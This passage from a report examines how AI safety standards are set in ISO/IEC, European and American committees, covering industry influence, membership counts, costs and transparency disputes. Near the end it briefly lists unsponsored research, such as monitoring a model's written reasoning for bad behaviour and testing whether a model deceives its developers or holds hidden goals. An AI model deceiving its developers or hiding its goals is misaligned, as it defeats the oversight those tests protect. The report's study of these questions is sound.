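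The effect on scrutiny depends on which step a committee shortens. With a zero draft, the experts have a complete text to criticise at the start, and they still hold the later votes.

Europe's emergency measures are riskier because they remove the final vote, which lets national bodies reject a draft that experts have revised after public consultation. If the European vote takes about as long as ISO's final ballot, skipping it saves around two months. That is a small gain on a project already 18 months late, and national bodies would lose a chance to catch a serious mistake introduced during the revision.

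The small drafting groups may save more time, since a few experienced people can agree on wording faster than a full working group. This arrangement also gives those people more influence over the text. The working group can still comment, but only after the small group has made its choices. National bodies are in a similar position when ISO fast-tracks an outside document.

The pause on new projects shifts the delay to other topics without reducing scrutiny. A new safety topic outside the Commission's request had to wait, however urgent it was. Committees have a limited number of experts, and a legal deadline leads them to focus on the subjects that lawmakers chose in 2023.

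Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the faster process has produced worse standards. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission told a complainant that JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant lists only among participants, and cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not publishing the minutes. During the inquiry, the Ombudsman also asked whether the Commission had the expertise to review the finished standards and whether it had checked any of the work along the way. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

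## Who decides what enters a standard

Closed records make it hard to find out who shaped Europe's AI standards. Some public evidence still exists about each stage at which people can influence a standard, starting with the research it draws on.

### Funding and proposals

Standards committees can only use studies that someone has funded. Frontier developers support some AI safety research through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. The Forum's *Publications* page lists reports on testing and risk thresholds, and announcements of grants from an AI Safety Fund. NIST says members of its research consortium contribute expertise, products, data or models.

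National bodies and liaison organisations can then propose projects to SC 42, and some countries consult the public first. BSI, for example, invited comments on a proposed framework for reporting AI incidents, including incidents that caused no harm. For a new American standard, NIST's (2025) procedures require a public notice that explains the need for the project and identifies the groups it is likely to affect. The notice must also list the kinds of interests that will make up the committee.

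These notices help outsiders learn about a project early, but they don't necessarily identify who wanted it. Roberts and Ziosi found that many standards bodies publish very little about who proposed a standard or helped draft it.

Companies can also agree on a position before the formal process starts. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) drew on its members' expertise and existing consensus. A researcher who comments alone may therefore compete with a position that several of the largest developers share.

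### The person who edits the draft

An editor maintains a standard's text and incorporates the committee's comments. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the ISO/IEC standards that Europe's AI committee, JTC 21, was drawing on. It identified an editor for seven of them. Six of the seven editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and then the European work on the same subject.

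The first draft matters because people who like it only have to defend it. Suppose a draft recommends that companies report failed safety tests. A member who wants to make reporting compulsory has to persuade the group to change the text, while a member who prefers a recommendation only has to object. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told the observatory that companies submit their internal policies as raw material. A company has less to change if the standard is close to its existing policy.

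Convenors, who lead the working groups, also have influence because they judge whether a group has reached consensus. The observatory reported that SC 42's convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia.

An editor's text can still be rejected later. American participants and large technology companies wanted ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality management standard for the EU's AI Act. Other experts objected that it covers organisations, while the Act covers products. They also objected to its definition of risk, which could let a company weigh danger to the public against its own profits. According to the observatory, the dispute delayed the European work by more than a year. The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this purpose.

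One expert who worked on both committees said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 considered using it to support a law. If so, SC 42 approved a definition that failed the first time somebody examined it with the public's interests in mind.

### Who sits on the committees

In April 2024, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed 42 participants in INCITS/AI, the committee that forms the US position on SC 42's drafts. Most were companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and some from other industries, such as John Deere and Visa. The list also included five federal agencies, two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on threats to humanity's survival. It included no recognisable trade union or consumer group.

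The list is probably incomplete, because it leaves out Google even though INCITS's *AI* page names a Google employee as the committee's vice chair. The other three officers work for CertientAI, Accenture and Microsoft.

Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of four other committees.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (Europe) | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
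| AFNOR (France) | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| BSI (United Kingdom) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Dutch national committee | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

The three national counts come from published lists. JTC 21 publishes no list, so the observatory searched LinkedIn and similar sources for people described as members by themselves or others. It could not confirm every name.

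However, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness surveyed the committee's members in March 2025, and the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told the observatory that industry still had the majority.

Both counts could be right. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the observatory missed 57 of them. It counted 78 company employees and consultants, so their share of the committee would be 39% if none of the missing experts came from industry, and 68% if all of them did.

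The measured industry share also depends on how consultants are classified. The observatory counted 24 consultants as industry, but some of them may have described themselves as independent in the survey. Without consultants, the industry share in the observatory's sample falls from 55% to 38%. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or how they classified themselves.

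A membership list also overstates how many people do the work. An officer of one national AI committee told the observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

### One vote per country

Only countries vote in SC 42, but a company with offices in many countries can join many national committees. Several interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some large technology companies place experts in several national committees, which help decide how each country votes. An expert quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory saw people from seven countries support the same view in a meeting and later realised they all had the same manager.

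When 40 countries vote on a draft, 11 votes against will block it. A company with experts in seven national committees could block the draft by persuading all seven and four more countries. A university or charity based in one country can usually influence only one vote directly.

The company still has to convince the other members of each national committee. The observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations to JTC 21. However, the rules require the head of a delegation to present the position its national committee agreed on. The head's influence comes more from experience and from helping to form that position.

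The time participants can spend may matter as much as their votes. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that well-paid specialists spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. These figures are one person's description, not measurements. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. At five hours a week, 18 months comes to about 390 hours, which someone working 80 hours a week would reach in about five weeks.

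The interviewees also said that small businesses and countries in the Global South were under-represented. Delegations from richer countries were larger and more active, while those from the Global South often abstained. But one interviewee described AI standards work as the most diverse they had ever taken part in.

In Europe, four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers have a legal right to take part but cannot vote. They can still lead parts of the work. Small Business Standards runs the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness.

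### Are the frontier developers still absent?

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards committees. A language model can run without a safety standard, so these developers had little reason to learn the committees' procedures and preferred faster organisations.

That had partly changed by 2026. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to join INCITS 594, a new American project that will write a framework for managing the distinctive risks of frontier AI, such as advanced cyberattacks and biological weapons. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, publicly supported the project, and ANSI chose Meserole to moderate a July session about it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

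The frontier developers therefore now have a joint representative close to the formal process. But ANSI did not announce who proposed INCITS 594, and no public record shows OpenAI itself on INCITS/AI or in SC 42. OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the 2024 membership list, but that list is too old and incomplete to establish whether either company is a member.

OpenAI belongs to NIST's consortium, according to MeriTalk. NIST also lists Anthropic and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as members. The consortium does research and has no vote on standards. OpenAI's most visible work on shared rules, such as maintaining the Model Context Protocol, is still outside the formal bodies.

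A developer that does not take part has less influence over the text, but the committee also loses the people who know the newest models best. Without them, it may write a test that is already too easy for those models.

### What it costs to take part and to read

A company or charity usually pays a membership fee to join a national body, and its experts normally cover their own travel. A multinational company can easily afford several memberships. Delays can hinder a small organisation as much as the fees do. A member of one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to access documents.

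The EU pays part of these costs for the four organisations with a right to take part. The European Commission gives these annual averages, which cover all their standards work and not only AI:

- €1.65 million for Small Business Standards;
- €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers;
- €833,000 for ECOS, which represents environmental groups;
- €366,000 for ETUC.

The Commission's evaluation found that EU money offsets most of the costs of groups such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). But ETUC's Natalia Giorgi described following the meetings and combining everyone's feedback as a full-time job. The money also helps these groups little in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, because their right to take part in European standardisation does not give them access to ISO and IEC.

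People outside the committees also have to buy the documents, since most standards bodies sell them. Suppose each one costs $200. Someone who wants to check ISO/IEC 42119-2, the overview of AI testing, also needs the two software-testing standards it relies on, and so would pay $600. Copyright rules may prevent the buyer from sharing the files with colleagues. A certification company can treat this as a business expense, but a student or journalist may give up. Fewer people then look for mistakes such as the apparent one in ISO/IEC 24029-2.

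In March 2024 the European Court of Justice reduced this problem in Europe by ruling that the public interest in free access to the law justified disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission considers that the ruling applies only after the EU has formally referenced a standard. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public consultation, but minutes and working papers remain closed. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether the public should see those records.

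### Who chooses to adopt

Companies can ignore a voluntary standard. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few companies had adopted international AI standards, with exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001. Nobody publishes data on which companies use which standards.

The interviewees gave several reasons. Industry groups and government institutes publish similar documents, and companies feel overwhelmed by the choice. Language models change so often that a certificate for one could soon lose its value. In some industries a few large customers can force their suppliers to get certified, but language models have customers in almost every industry, so no small group has that power.

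Governments can create demand for a standard by referring to it in law. International work then spreads quickly because European bodies often adopt ISO/IEC texts. ETUC (2025) reported that most of the 11 AI documents CEN and CENELEC had published came from ISO/IEC. Those who influence an SC 42 draft can therefore also influence European practice.

The Commission decides which finished standards the EU will reference. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and structure. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the EU has referenced it.

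### How governments steer

Governments also influence standards before adoption. A NIST plan (2019) described four levels of involvement for federal agencies: monitoring, participation, influencing and leading. NIST often works at the influencing and leading levels. It supplies editors to SC 42, chooses the topics of its zero drafts, and has said it wants international standards to incorporate the AI RMF (NIST). It also founded and co-chairs the federal government's AI Standards Coordination Working Group, according to Schlenoff.

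NIST's priorities depend partly on the president's. Besides ordering a revision of the AI RMF, the Trump administration has changed the agency's research programme. In 2026 NIST removed "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium, which FedScoop connected to a wider shift under Trump. In an official notice, NIST ties the consortium's work to an executive order on American leadership in AI and to the AI Action Plan (NIST). The consortium's aims now include investment and economically beneficial adoption, though NIST expects much of the earlier work to continue.

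Schlenoff calls NIST a "neutral convener" of people with different views and credits it with helping the United States shape AI governance. NIST can do both when the disagreement is among Americans, but this is harder in SC 42, where other countries may see an American draft as an attempt to gain an advantage.

Rivalry with China adds to this suspicion. NIST (2026) describes part of CAISI's job as assessing "adversary AI systems". The EU reportedly left ETSI, its telecommunications standards body, out of the AI Act work because it thought American and Chinese companies had too much influence there.

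Committee members do not divide neatly by country, however. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, but in January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory described the committee's chair as a vice president of the research arm of the Chinese company Huawei. The organization also counted four people each from Huawei, Microsoft and IBM on JTC 21.

Fort suggests choosing which countries take part based on the task. Like-minded governments would set safety thresholds, China would be included in standards that build trust, such as incident response plans, and as many countries as possible would work on interpretability methods. This would avoid some political disputes, but a threshold set without China might have little effect on Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models.

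### The charge of capture

Critics argue that companies have captured the process and that it serves the businesses it is supposed to restrain. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes research by Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, that makes this case. They argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit themselves and so weaken protection for the people affected. For politically contested digital products, they want the Commission to take charge and issue "common specifications" instead.

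Corporate Europe Observatory describes how companies might capture standard-setting. Because requirements cost them money, they push for recommendations instead, or for rules that specify procedures but not outcomes. A hiring system could then follow every required procedure and still discriminate.

The Commission replies that companies have technical knowledge the committees need and are the main users of the finished standards. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. These are good reasons to let companies take part, but they don't justify secrecy about whom people work for, since consultants could name their clients and still contribute their expertise.

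Defenders of the process also point out that consensus rules give a determined minority some power. A committee has to deal with serious objections, and objectors stopped JTC 21 from simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001. Civil society members told the observatory they were making a difference in the working groups. But companies can use the same rules to delay a strict standard, and some interviewees suspected them of doing so deliberately. Objectors also have to attend meetings, which is difficult for someone with five hours a week for standards work.

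Government staff provide another safeguard. Seven Commission officials, mostly from its AI Office, are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and warn experts when a draft departs from it, but they do not vote or write the text. American officials have more power because they can vote in INCITS/AI, but they held only five of the 42 places on the 2024 list.

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about transparency and balance to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission and concluded that the standards receive a meaningful review before approval. It also asked for more transparency. The decision was about the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle whether companies dominate the drafting.

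The rules may soon change. The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026).

Public evidence can show who attends more easily than whose views prevail. To prove that companies had captured a committee, a researcher would need a clause that protected the public, a company's proposal to weaken it, and the committee's reasons for agreeing, but those records are closed. The code of conduct for European committees forbids participants from revealing who said what unless they have permission. Even European Commission officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

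A weak clause is poor evidence by itself that companies weakened it. ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets no pass mark for robustness, which suits companies, but researchers had not produced a defensible number either. Better evidence would be a case in which company experts defeated a proposal to include a well-tested measure. No such case is on the public record for AI safety, but that proves little because so few records are open.

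### Research without a sponsor

Safety research can also fail to enter a standard when nobody opposes it, because nobody brings it to a committee. Companies or government have worked on the topics below, but most have no known project at a standards body.

| Research topic | Who has taken it up | Formal standards project |
|---|---|---|
| Managing frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons | Frontier Model Forum, NIST | INCITS 594, since 2026; none known in SC 42 |
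| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Frontier Model Forum, the White House | None known, though INCITS 594 might cover them |
| Reading a model's written reasoning to detect bad behaviour | Frontier Model Forum, in a January 2026 brief | None known |
| Testing whether a model deceives its developers | Apollo Research and others | None known |
| Monitoring how deployed systems affect society | NIST, as part of its work on monitoring | None among SC 42's projects in June 2024 |

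The first topic has a sponsor because frontier developers already write their own safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares those frameworks with international risk management standards to find ways each could strengthen the other. Its contributors came from safety research groups as well as MLCommons and the Standards Council of Canada, so safety researchers and standards developers do work together outside the committees.

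Companies have less incentive to support standard tests for deception than standards for agent identity checks. A company that sells identity software gains customers if a standard requires better checks, but an AI developer gains much less from a test that might show its own model to be deceptive, especially if the test delays a release. The organisations most interested in such a test are small research groups, government institutes and perhaps insurers.

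Europe's rules for including the public do not fill this gap, because none of the four groups with a right to take part represents AI safety researchers. Other civil society organisations active in JTC 21 include 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit. They work mainly on children's rights, equality and bias, so they are unlikely to propose a test for whether a model has hidden goals.

A safety group would therefore probably need to join a national committee and keep somebody there for years. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from the Global South. They also suggest crediting academics for contributions to standards, much as journals credit them through citations. At present, a researcher could spend 18 months learning the procedures and several more years on a draft without having any published work to show for it, because ISO and IEC do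 not reveal who wrote which clause.
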